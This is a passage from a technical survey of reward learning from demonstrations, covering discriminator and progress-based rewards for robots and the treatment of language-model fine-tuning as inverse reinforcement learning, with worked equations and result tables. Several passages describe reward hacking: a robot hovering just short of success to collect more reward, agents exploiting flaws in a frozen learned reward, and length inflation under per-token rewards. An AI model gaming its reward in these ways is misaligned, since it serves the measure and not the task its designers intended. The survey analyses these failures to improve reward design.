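GAIL's discriminator provides no usable reward once the learner matches the expert. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) instead trains the discriminator to separate successful attempts from failed ones. That difference remains as the learner improves because the earlier failures stay in the training data.

For longer tasks, DrS trains one discriminator per stage. A programmer writes a yes-or-no test for each stage, such as whether the gripper holds the door handle. The discriminator for stage $k$ learns to separate attempts that got past that stage from attempts that didn't. With $D_k$ as its output, a state $s'$ in stage $k$ earns

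$$R(s')=k+\tfrac13\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big)$$

The second term stays between −1/3 and 1/3, so a state in stage 1 has a reward between 0.67 and 1.33, and a state in stage 2 has one between 1.67 and 2.33. Reaching the next stage therefore always raises the reward. The robot receives this reward at every step, so the task has to continue after success. If the task ended at success, the robot could collect more total reward by hovering just short of it.

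DrS needs a success signal and a simulator or sensors that can run the stage tests, but demonstrations are optional. Mu and colleagues learned rewards in the ManiSkill simulator, then used them to train new agents on different objects. For picking and placing, they learned the reward on 74 objects and reused it on 1,600 others. The numbers were 10 and 50 for taps, and 4 and 6 for cabinet doors. On the pick-and-place and tap tasks, the new agents did about as well as agents trained with hand-written rewards. For the cabinet doors, two stage tests replaced more than 100 lines of reward code.

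The learned reward depends heavily on the stage tests, though. When Mu and colleagues treated picking and placing as a single stage, the reward failed to train new agents.

### Learning from failed attempts

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, do without stage tests and use the time at which each state occurs. The last states of a successful attempt are probably close to the goal. The last states of a failed attempt are probably close to a trap, a situation the robot can't easily escape, such as having pushed the object off the table. A state at step $t$ of an attempt lasting $T$ steps gets the weight

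$$w(t)=1-\Big(1-\frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}\Big)^{t}$$

A neural network learns to predict $w(t)$ for states from successes and $-w(t)$ for states from failures. With $T=10$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 8 are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.97, so early steps hardly count. Li and colleagues derive $w(t)$ as the probability that the robot has already reached the goal or a trap. However, the formula also applies the chance of reaching one at step $t$ to all earlier steps, so it is safer to treat $w(t)$ as a weighting curve than as a probability.

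TW-CRL starts training with only successful demonstrations: five in a simple maze, 35 in each of two mazes with traps, and 10 for each of two robot-arm tasks. It then uses the learner's own failures as negative examples. TW-CRL had the highest average return on seven of eight simulated benchmarks and was within 0.01 of the best on the eighth. In the harder trap maze, it scored 201, compared with 114 for GAIL, the next best.

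GAIL used less information than TW-CRL, which also learns from which practice attempts succeeded. SASR is a fairer comparison because it is a reward-shaping method that also learns from failures. TW-CRL scored 253 to SASR's 196 in the first trap maze, and 201 to SASR's 64 in the second.

### A few demonstrations of one task and many of others

With only a handful of demonstrations, a robot may never have seen the task done with the objects where they are now. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, address this by splitting the reward into two parts:

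$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The general part, $d$, is a discriminator trained on demonstrations of many tasks. Given one demonstration and a state-action pair, it estimates whether the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. Its negative training examples are pairs from other tasks and from the learner's own practice.

The task-specific part rewards the robot for getting closer to states that the expert visited. The function $p$ estimates the distance to the nearest such state without needing distance labels. Training raises $p$ at the states the learner visits, but penalises nonzero values at expert states and drops of more than a fixed amount $\zeta$ in one step. If the learner has reached an expert state from some other state in three steps, $p$ should be at most $3\zeta$ at the starting state, so the shortest known route sets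 the limit. Liu and Zhang set $\zeta$ to 0.001 and $\lambda$ to 100, so each step towards the expert's states earns a reward of about 0.1.

The method used 2 to 25 demonstrations of each target task, plus 200 of each of several related tasks. Its success rate averaged 81% across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The best competing method, a form of behaviour cloning pretrained on the related tasks, averaged 41%. Using either part of the reward alone worked less well than using both. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the method no longer had a clear advantage over standard ones.

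Unlike a DrS reward, this reward can't train a new policy from scratch, as Liu and Zhang acknowledge, because it develops alongside one particular learner.

### Scoring how far a task has advanced

Outside a simulator, exact states and stage tests are hard to obtain. A progress model instead uses camera images and a task description to estimate how much of the task is complete, as a number between 0 and 1. This method is closely related to IRL, but it scores completion directly, without inferring a reward that explains the expert's actions.

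The easiest progress labels to produce are based on elapsed time. In a successful demonstration that runs from $t_0$ to $t_S$, frame $t$ gets the label $(t-t_0)/(t_S-t_0)$, so the task counts as half done at the middle frame. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of these models, note that such labels are easy to produce in large numbers but assume that progress increases steadily with time.

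*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan et al., 2026) turns the scores into a dense reward by adding a potential-based shaping term, with predicted progress as the potential, to the original success reward.

### Later frames are not always better

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 episodes of a real robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. They marked the stages of each episode and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp. In 263 episodes, the robot made a mistake and recovered. Every episode ends in success, so clock labels rise steadily from 0 to 1 in all of them, including these 263.

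The error in the clock labels depends on who controlled the robot. When people operated it, about 1% of parcel episodes and 7% of bottle episodes contained a mistake. When a policy handled the bottles and a person intervened only to correct it, 73% of episodes contained one. The assumption that later is better is therefore a good approximation for expert demonstrations, which progress models are usually trained on, but a poor one for the learner's behaviour, which they have to score.

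Episodes with mistakes need different progress targets. Suppose the second of four equal stages takes progress from 0.25 to 0.5 over 100 frames, and the robot drops a bottle at frame 40 and starts to recover at frame 60. Labels based on elapsed time within the stage would give 0.40 at frame 60. Wang and colleagues let progress fall during the mistake at the rate it had been rising, so it goes from 0.35 to 0.30 and then climbs more steeply to 0.5. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) resets the current stage to zero after a physical failure but keeps the credit for finished stages, so progress drops to 0.25. Both targets are conventions, since nobody measured how much work was lost.

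Wang and colleagues trained a model called REMORA on their targets. It keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. When two stages look alike, the predictions can have two peaks, and REMORA outputs the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the median of the same predictions.

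SARM, an earlier stage-based model trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5 points and ranked the frames slightly better. Only 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, and most frames in those episodes were normal, so these averages are weak evidence of how well either model handles mistakes. A common alternative measure, which checks whether scores rise with time, is worse for this purpose because it penalises a model for correctly lowering its score.

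Nie and colleagues tested how much the assumption harms policy learning. They labelled mistakes with comparisons instead of numbers. For example, if a cup slips from the gripper, progress should be lower after the slip than just before it or after the robot picks the cup up again. Adding these comparisons to clock labels raised the average success rate during training from 19.6% to 36.7% on four simulated tasks. Instead adding judgements about which whole attempt was better left the rate almost unchanged, at 19.4%.

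The clock labels were still useful for setting the scale. A model that continued training on the comparisons alone scored almost every frame in an attempt within a range of 0.002, which leaves hardly any reward to learn from.

On recordings in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, the model trained only on clock labels satisfied 42% of the comparisons, and the combined model satisfied 54%. The combined model's reward almost doubled average success even though it failed nearly half of these comparisons. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a reward can improve a policy without representing progress accurately.

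Progress scores can also separate good actions from bad ones within successful attempts. Cao, Zheng and colleagues collected 12 successful recordings for each of two assembly tasks, which took three to five minutes each. They trained policies by behaviour cloning on these and 20 earlier demonstrations, giving more weight to actions followed by larger gains in predicted progress. The weighted policy succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on a model aeroplane, compared with 6 for an unweighted policy, and in 8 trials on a model car, compared with 5. These results are encouraging, but a difference of three trials could easily be luck.

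### What an error costs when every step has a reward

Errors in a dense reward can add up over many steps. In the corridor, the optimal advantage is 0 for moving from B and −0.1 for waiting there. Suppose a learned version is 0.2 too high everywhere. Moving still has the higher reward, 0.2 against 0.1, so a robot that picks the highest immediate reward behaves correctly. But a robot that maximises its return waits forever, because with a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 0.1 at every step adds up to 1, which is more than the 0.2 for moving.

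This kind of error is realistic. Knox and colleagues learned advantages from comparisons between trajectory fragments of equal length, which don't change when a constant is added to every reward. As a partial remedy, they included fragments that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is zero. This pushed the highest reward in each state closer to zero.

Potential-based shaping prevents this build-up, so even a bad progress model leaves the best policy unchanged if the reward for success is correct. It can still slow learning down, however. *Robometer* (2026) presents a progress model trained partly on comparisons between whole attempts, with examples in which predicted progress falls sharply after the robot drops something. Nie and colleagues compared it with their own model, with Robo-Dopamine, which predicts changes in progress between pairs of frames, and with the success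 reward alone. These are the success rates on four sets of simulated tasks after a fixed amount of practice:

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 37% | 47% | 66% | 27% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 37% | 58% | 64% | 32% |
| Robometer | 34% | 61% | 56% | 41% |
| Event2Reward | 47% | 72% | 76% | 55% |

On the Goal tasks, learners did ten points worse with Robometer than with no dense reward, but Robometer did help on real robots. After 30 minutes of training on three precise insertion tasks, average success was 23% with the success reward alone, 38% with Robometer and 60% with Event2Reward.

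Learners also seek out states where the learned reward is too high. Mu and colleagues tested ORIL, which learns its reward from a fixed dataset. The agents trained on that reward never succeeded, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the agents exploiting flaws in the reward. Li and colleagues, like Liu and Zhang, keep updating the reward on the learner's latest behaviour, which may correct such flaws. A frozen reward is easier to reuse, but it has to be accurate for behaviour that was not in its training data.

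Dense rewards can be slow and expensive to compute. When Cao, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-6 to score progress, each query took about 42 seconds, and scoring a recording of under six minutes once per second cost about $38. Their own 4-billion-parameter model took 0.16 seconds per query.

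## Does fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations already yield a dense reward?

Robots lack reliable action probabilities in states the expert never visited, but language models seem to avoid this problem. They assign a probability to every possible next word after any text, and fine-tuning on example responses moves those probabilities towards an expert's. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fine-tuning already produces a reward for every word, without a separate reward-learning stage.

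### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the corresponding MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit, and rewards are not discounted.

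Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict each token of the example responses, so it is behaviour cloning on text. At every step the model computes a raw score (logit) for each token in its vocabulary, exponentiates the logits, and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. The same formula gives a noisily rational expert's action probabilities, with soft Q-values in place of logits.

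### The fine-tuning loss as a case of IQ-Learn

IQ-Learn searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. On the text MDP, without a penalty on the reward, it maximises

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens in the response. Each term of the sum is the reward that $Q$ implies for one token. Li, Vu and colleagues add and subtract $V(s_t)$ in each term and use $Q-V=\log\pi$, so that each term becomes

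$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\big[V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Over the whole response, the differences in brackets add up to the first value minus the last. The last value is zero because the text has ended, and the first, $V(s_0)$, cancels against the last term of $J$. This leaves the log-probability of the demonstrated tokens, which is the SFT objective.

The proof is correct, but it uses the same cancellation that links IQ-Learn without its penalty to behaviour cloning on any task. The reward also remains undetermined, as it does for any noisily rational expert. Adding 5 to every logit in one state changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, but it raises $V$ in that state by 5 and so changes the implied reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the argument and concludes that the logits are the soft Q-function, but they are only one of infinitely many Q-functions that maximise the objective.

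The loss can also be interpreted as using an extremely sparse reward. *GFT* (2026) shows that the SFT gradient equals a reinforcement learning gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, weighted by one over the response's probability. The equivalence with IQ-Learn therefore doesn't establish by itself that SFT learns a dense reward. The better argument is that the trained model gives a probability for every token of any response, including responses that nobody demonstrated.

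Li, Vu and colleagues interpret those probabilities through potential-based shaping. Like any soft advantage, a token's log-probability equals the reward plus a shaping term, with $V$ as the potential:

$$\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The log-probability and $r$ therefore have the same best policies, so we don't need to compute $V$, which the logits determine only up to an arbitrary offset in each state.

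### A half-trained model as the baseline

Plain log-probabilities make a poor reward in practice because they are never positive, so every extra token can only lower the total. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 10-token answer scores −6.9 and a 100-token answer scores −69. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT, which makes the reward a log-ratio:

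$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

A token whose probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in the second half of training gets a reward of 0.18, and one whose probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4 gets −0.22.

Li, Vu and colleagues illustrate this reward with an arithmetic question. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much after that, and she works 45 hours. In the correct answer, her overtime pay is 5 × 1.2 × $10 = $60 and her total pay is $460. They changed the 1.2 in this answer to 2.2, which makes the overtime $110 and the total $510. The first "2" of the wrong number received a low reward, as did the wrong total, while most other tokens scored about the same as before.

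A dense reward should behave this way, but this is a single example, and the researchers inserted the error by hand. A model's own errors are harder to catch with this method because the model must have assigned those tokens fairly high probability to generate them.

### Training on the recovered reward

The training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the final SFT model and computes rewards using frozen copies of that model and the checkpoint. The model being trained writes a response to a prompt. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the probability of each token in proportion to the total reward from that token onwards.

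Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts and responses from Open-Orca, a public dataset with answers written by larger language models. They reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning, so new prompts could not explain any gain. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers after reinforcement learning with those of its SFT version, with ties counting as half a win.

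They also tested two other methods that need only demonstrations. SPIN treats each demonstration as better than the model's own response to the same prompt, and trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit preferences without a separate reward model. GSIL also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own responses, but derives its loss from imitation learning. A further comparison paid the whole log-ratio reward at the end of the response. Each cell gives the win rate over SFT on AlpacaEval, then on the harder Arena-Hard:

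| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 55.2 / 53.3 | 55.5 / 51.4 | 58.3 / 55.0 | 58.6 / 54.7 |
| GSIL | 58.1 / 56.7 | 56.2 / 53.3 | 59.2 / 54.8 | 60.3 / 57.1 |
| Reward paid at the end | 57.9 / 60.3 | 55.9 / 54.6 | 46.6 / 49.8 | 65.6 / 58.0 |
| Dense-Path REINFORCE | 60.6 / 62.5 | 57.3 / 55.2 | 61.0 / 60.7 | 66.7 / 58.9 |
| With the value terms kept | 58.8 / 59.3 | 55.0 / 52.9 | 53.9 / 51.8 | 63.5 / 56.0 |
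| Without the checkpoint | 49.8 / 46.4 | 46.6 / 44.9 | 44.5 / 40.3 | 50.6 / 48.1 |

The full method beat SFT on every model, with gains of 0.2 to 0.5 points on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10. The checkpoint was essential. Without it, the win rate of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 60.6% to 49.8% on AlpacaEval and from 62.5% to 46.4% on Arena-Hard. A checkpoint from about halfway through SFT worked best. Earlier ones presumably give noisier rewards, and later ones are so similar to the final model that the rewards are small.

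Giving the reward token by token made a large difference only on Mistral. On the other three models the advantage was between 0.6 and 2.7 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and these smaller gaps could be due to chance.

In theory, the dense and end-of-response rewards have the same objective, because without discounting they give a response the same total reward. The expected REINFORCE gradient is also the same, because a token can't affect earlier rewards, and leaving them out of its score only removes noise. The benefit of a dense reward here is therefore a less noisy gradient estimate. All four models shared one set of hyperparameters, so the end-of-response version may have failed on Mistral because those settings didn't suit it.

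### Where the improvement can come from

It is odd that a model can improve by training on its own probabilities. Suppose we train a policy $\pi$ on the plain log-probabilities and include the entropy bonus that the theory assumes. The objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are equal. The best policy is therefore the SFT model itself, as it should be, since the reward was constructed to explain that model. Any improvement has to come from departing from this setup.

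One departure is to drop the entropy bonus, so that probability concentrates on the most likely responses. An earlier paper, *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024), suggests why this might help. It shows that SFT minimises the KL divergence from the expert's distribution of responses to the model's. This heavily penalises the model for giving little probability to anything the expert might write, so the model spreads its probability widely. Minimising the divergence in the other direction penalises responses the expert would not write, and favours a narrower range of good responses. The paper proposes training a discriminator to do this, as in GAIL, and does not extract a reward from the SFT model.

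Concentration alone probably doesn't explain the results of Dense-Path REINFORCE. Sampling at a lower temperature also concentrates an SFT model's output, yet Li, Vu and colleagues found that their model kept a clear advantage on another set of prompts, from the LIMA dataset, when they varied the temperature of both models. Training on the plain log-probabilities without an entropy bonus also concentrates the output, but made the models worse.

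The other departure is the checkpoint. Suppose training maximises the log-ratio reward, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the SFT model. The best policy for whole responses $y$ is then

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This continues in the direction SFT was already moving. For example, if there are only two possible responses and SFT raised the probability of one from 50% to 60%, $\beta=1$ raises it further to 69% and $\beta=0.1$ to 99%.

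Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tested such extrapolation directly. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher's probabilities score each token. Yang and colleagues rewarded the student with the log-ratio of the teacher to a reference model, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, and penalised its KL divergence from the reference. The best policy satisfies

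$$\log\pi=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}+(\lambda-1)\big(\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

up to a normalising constant. With $\lambda=1$ the student just copies the teacher, and with a larger $\lambda$ it goes further.

The teacher in their main test was a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems with checked answers, and the reference was the same model before that training. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 15.4% for the reference, 46.0% for the teacher and 46.5% for a student with $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=1.25$, the student reached 48.0%. The teacher reached only 46.9% after another 100 training steps, so extra training alone does not explain the student's advantage. At $\lambda=1.5$, training could become unstable and performance fall.

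This supports the idea that a log-ratio can be used to surpass the model it came from, but Yang and colleagues extrapolated cautiously. Their $\lambda=1.25$ corresponds to $1/\beta=0.25$ in the earlier formula. Li, Vu and colleagues report a KL weight of 0.00001, which makes $1/\beta$ 100,000 if the penalty applies to divergence from the SFT model, as is usual.

The best policy would then almost always give the response whose probability had grown by the largest factor, even if that response remained very improbable. A response that went from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one that went from 10% to 30% has a log-ratio of 1.1. The learning rate was small and training was short, so the models evidently stopped well before that point. The measured gains therefore show that a little training on this reward helps, but they don't show that it is safe to maximise.

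The teacher of Yang and colleagues had become much more accurate than its reference, so further change in the same direction was likely to help. By contrast, the second half of SFT makes a model's answers more like those in Open-Orca. Continuing in that direction should exaggerate whatever distinguishes those answers, which could include their style as well as their quality.

### What the subtraction does to the reward

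Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability does not preserve the best policies. A potential-based term has to add up to the same total for every complete response to a prompt, and the checkpoint's log-probability differs between responses. Three possible responses show how the ranking can change:

| Response | Checkpoint | Final SFT model | Log-probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
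| B | 10% | 30% | −1.20 | 1.10 |
| C | 40% | 20% | −1.61 | −0.69 |

Response A has the highest log-probability, but response B has the highest log-ratio, so the argument that log-probabilities are a shaped reward doesn't apply to the reward that Li, Vu and colleagues use.

In an appendix, they argue that subtracting the checkpoint changes returns only by the difference between the two models' values at a state. That would be true if both models were optimal for the same reward $r$. But with $V$ fixed at zero when the text ends, each reward has only one noisily rational policy, so the two models would be identical and the log-ratio would be zero for every token. The log-ratio is useful as a reward only because the two models imply different rewards. It is better understood as the change in the implied reward over the second half of training, plus a shaping term.

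DPO offers another justification. If a model is the best policy for some reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, then the log-ratio of its probabilities to the reference's equals that reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that SFT learns an implicit reward of this form. But any two models that give every response a positive probability satisfy the identity for some reward, even if the reference is a good model and the other is a worse one derived from it, so the identity doesn't show that the reward is worth maximising.

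The choice of reference determines what the reward measures. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model for both terms and defines the reward as the log-probability of a response when the prompt includes a demonstration, minus its log-probability when the prompt does not. This isolates the effect of the demonstration more directly than using a checkpoint as the reference, but it assumes that a model shown a demonstration behaves almost as the best policy would.

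### From short answers to long ones

Li, Vu and colleagues write that subtracting the checkpoint cancels the bias towards short responses, but the subtraction can introduce a bias towards long ones. When the next token comes from the SFT model, its expected log-ratio is the KL divergence between the SFT model and the checkpoint at that point in the text, which is never negative. In the 50%-to-60% example, the average is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.02 per token. The reward for a response of 500 such tokens would average about 10, whether or not the response needed to be that long.

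Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, ran into this problem with nearly the same reward. Their reference was the pretrained model instead of a half-trained checkpoint, and they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and trains a second network to estimate values. When they gave the reward at each token, responses grew longer and longer, and quality fell. They fixed this by giving the whole log-ratio at the end token, the arrangement that did worse in Li, Vu and colleagues' experiments.

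Zhang, Qiu and colleagues blamed the non-negative rewards that almost every token received. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same rewards add up to the same total when given at the end. The difference probably also depends on how PPO, with its imperfect value estimates, assigns credit to individual tokens. A half-trained checkpoint should give a smaller surplus per token than a pretrained model, which may be one reason Dense-Path REINFORCE could use per-token rewards.

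Length also complicates the win rates, because automated judges tend to favour longer answers. In one test, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues added 9,000 demonstrations to SFT whose prompts overlapped with those used for reinforcement learning. LLaMA-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 14.3% after SFT to 23.5% after PPO, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. In their main test with Mistral-7B, where SFT used no demonstrations with overlapping prompts, the length-corrected rate rose from 9.0% to 12.5%, compared with only 5.8% for SPIN. Yang and colleagues also found that extrapolation lengthened responses, though they measured their gains by checking answers for accuracy.

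Li, Vu and colleagues report win rates without correcting for length, so some of the advantage over SFT could come from longer answers. A length-controlled comparison would be the most useful addition to their results.

### Two guarantees that promise little

Li, Vu and colleagues offer two theorems to support training on the recovered reward. The first concerns the reward that best separates a policy $\pi$ from the expert, $\hat r(\pi)$. It bounds the distance of this reward from the reward $r^\star$ at the solution of the IRL problem:

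$$\|\hat r(\pi)-r^\star\|\le\frac1\mu\,\|d_\pi-d_E\|_*$$

Here $d_\pi$ and $d_E$ are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. The constant $\mu$ measures how strongly the penalty $\psi(r)$ curves upwards. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be positive, which makes the penalty strongly convex.

The proof also assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the solution. These two assumptions are almost never compatible. At the solution, the gradient of the penalty equals the expert's occupancy measure minus the learner's, so an exact match makes the gradient zero. A strongly convex penalty has a zero gradient at only one reward, whatever the demonstrations contain. For a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere, and its noisily rational policy chooses every token uniformly at random. The match can therefore be exact only if the expert also chooses tokens uniformly at random.

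Replacing $d_E$ with the occupancy measure of the policy at the solution repairs the proof. The result still doesn't apply to SFT, because the equivalence with IQ-Learn holds only without this penalty, and the bound goes to infinity as $\mu$ goes to zero. The theorem is also about $\hat r(\pi)$, while Dense-Path REINFORCE trains on a log-ratio between two models.

The second theorem says when an improvement under the recovered reward $\hat r$ guarantees an improvement under the true reward $r$. If training raises the recovered return by $m$, then the true return changes by at least

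$$m-2H\max_{s,a}|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|$$

For a response of 500 tokens and an error of at most 0.1 per token, the subtracted term is 2 × 500 × 0.1 = 100, so the true return could fall even if the recovered return rose by 99. A bound of 0.1 is also optimistic, because it must hold for every possible token in every possible text, including very unlikely tokens.

The factor $2H$ allows for two policies with no text in common. A version based on how much the policy changed would be tighter for small updates, but small updates also produce a small $m$. The bound is valid, but it can't explain why this reward worked in these experiments.

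### A reward model inside every language model?

A few months before *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, made a broader claim. Pretraining also consists of predicting the next token, so they argue that any language model already contains a general-purpose reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. They keep the value terms:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

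When the reward is summed over a complete response, the values cancel except for the one at the prompt, so the total ranks responses to the same prompt by their log-probability. Using this reward with a pretrained model assumes that the people who wrote its training text were near-optimal experts. If a misconception is common in that text, repeating it earns a high reward. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training on the endogenous reward could amplify a model's biases.

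They tested the reward by using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through further training, to choose the better of two responses. On RM-Bench it averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. Its advantage was mostly in chat, where it scored 84.7%. It scored 56.7% in maths and 53.2% in code, not far above guessing. Instructions in the prompt could change the reward. On a set of academic preferences, accuracy was 76.9% with an academic instruction and 30.4% with an entertainment one.

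In their experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues used a slightly different reward from the one in the theory, giving later tokens less weight. They multiplied the weight by 0.95 per token in some tests, and by 0.93 per token down to a floor of 0.03 on RM-Bench. At 0.95, the first 50 tokens account for more than 90% of the weight in a long response. With this discounting, the values no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on the offsets of the logits, which next-token prediction leaves undetermined. In contrast, Li, Vu and colleagues found that no discounting worked best in their own training.

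Li, Xu and colleagues also claim to prove that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward improves on the original model. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any log-probability, their bound on the original model's shortfall from the expert grows with $H^2\epsilon$, and their bound for the new model grows with $H\epsilon$. Both are upper bounds, so the smaller one doesn't prove that the new model performs better. The theorem also assumes that the expert is noisily rational but that the new policy is trained without an entropy bonus. With the bonus, the original model is already the best policy for the endogenous reward.

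They apply this reasoning to a second round of training, arguing that a policy already optimal for its own reward cannot be improved by training on that reward. The same is true of the first round if the entropy bonus is kept. In practice, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the reward raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. They compared the two models at a sampling temperature of 0.6, so it is unclear how much of the gain the original model could have achieved by always choosing its most probable next token.

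Better evidence on the quality of implicit rewards comes from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which compared them with explicit rewards using the same language model, data and loss function. The implicit version computed the reward from the model's token probabilities, while the explicit version used a small added layer applied to the model's internal representations. The implicit version tended to generalise worse, especially when the wording of responses changed, because it relied more on superficial features of the tokens. A sentence and its paraphrase can have very different probabilities.

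## Can a reward learned from examples train a language model to reason and write?

If the rewards inside a language model depend too much on wording, an alternative is to train a separate reward model on the same demonstrations. This would be most useful for tasks that have plenty of good example answers but no verifier, a program or rule that checks whether an answer is correct. A verifier can check a sum or run a program's tests, but nobody has a reliable one for poems or research proposals. Several recent methods therefore train a discriminator to tell expert text from the learner's and use its score as the reward, as GAIL does with robot movements.

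*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, gives the usual argument for preferring a learned reward to SFT. A model trained only on expert text can drift into text unlike its training data, whereas a learned reward lets it train on its own responses.

### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but most collections of expert answers leave the reasoning out. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, explain why that is a problem for SFT. The probability of an expert's answer $a$ to a question $q$ is a sum over every line of reasoning $z$ that could lead to it:

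$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z\pi(a,z\mid q)$$

There are far too many lines of reasoning to add up, and SFT on the bare answers only trains the model to answer directly.

Learning a reward for answers avoids the sum. If the learner maximises that reward with a KL penalty, the gradient for the reward is a difference between the expert's answers and the learner's, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and doesn't involve the reasoning. The learner can use any reasoning, and reinforcement learning favours reasoning that leads to expert-like answers.

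RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, uses one language model as both learner and discriminator. The discriminator compares the learner's answer with the expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The discriminator gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, the learner gets 1 if the discriminator picks wrongly, and both get a smaller reward for a tie. Without ties, the discriminator would have to guess when the learner was as good as the expert, which would make the rewards random. RARO trains both roles with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

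In Countdown, a puzzle about combining four integers to make 24, RARO solved 54.4% of problems, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for training with a verifier. On DeepMath, a set of harder maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with RARO, 42.3% with SFT and 66.2% with a verifier. GPT-5 preferred the same model's poems to the experts' 25.0% of the time after RARO, compared with 5.9% after SFT. Training on poems was less stable, with rewards that swung up and down.

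### Quality or style?

A discriminator learns to tell the learner's texts from the experts', and quality is only one of the clues it can use. If the learner uses bullet points and the experts don't, the discriminator can be right every time without following the argument, and the learner will first learn to stop using bullet points. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in training a model to write stories. A discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the learner's stories oscillated widely during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model.

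Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels instead. Their method, R-AIRL, needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. The positive examples are the expert's responses and any learner responses with the same final answer as the expert's. The negative examples are the other learner responses and expert responses with errors inserted. For maths, the researchers flipped operators and changed numbers. For medical and science questions, they had ChatGPT write plausible arguments for wrong options. The expert's and learner's writing styles both appear among the positive and negative examples, so style alone can't distinguish positive from negative.

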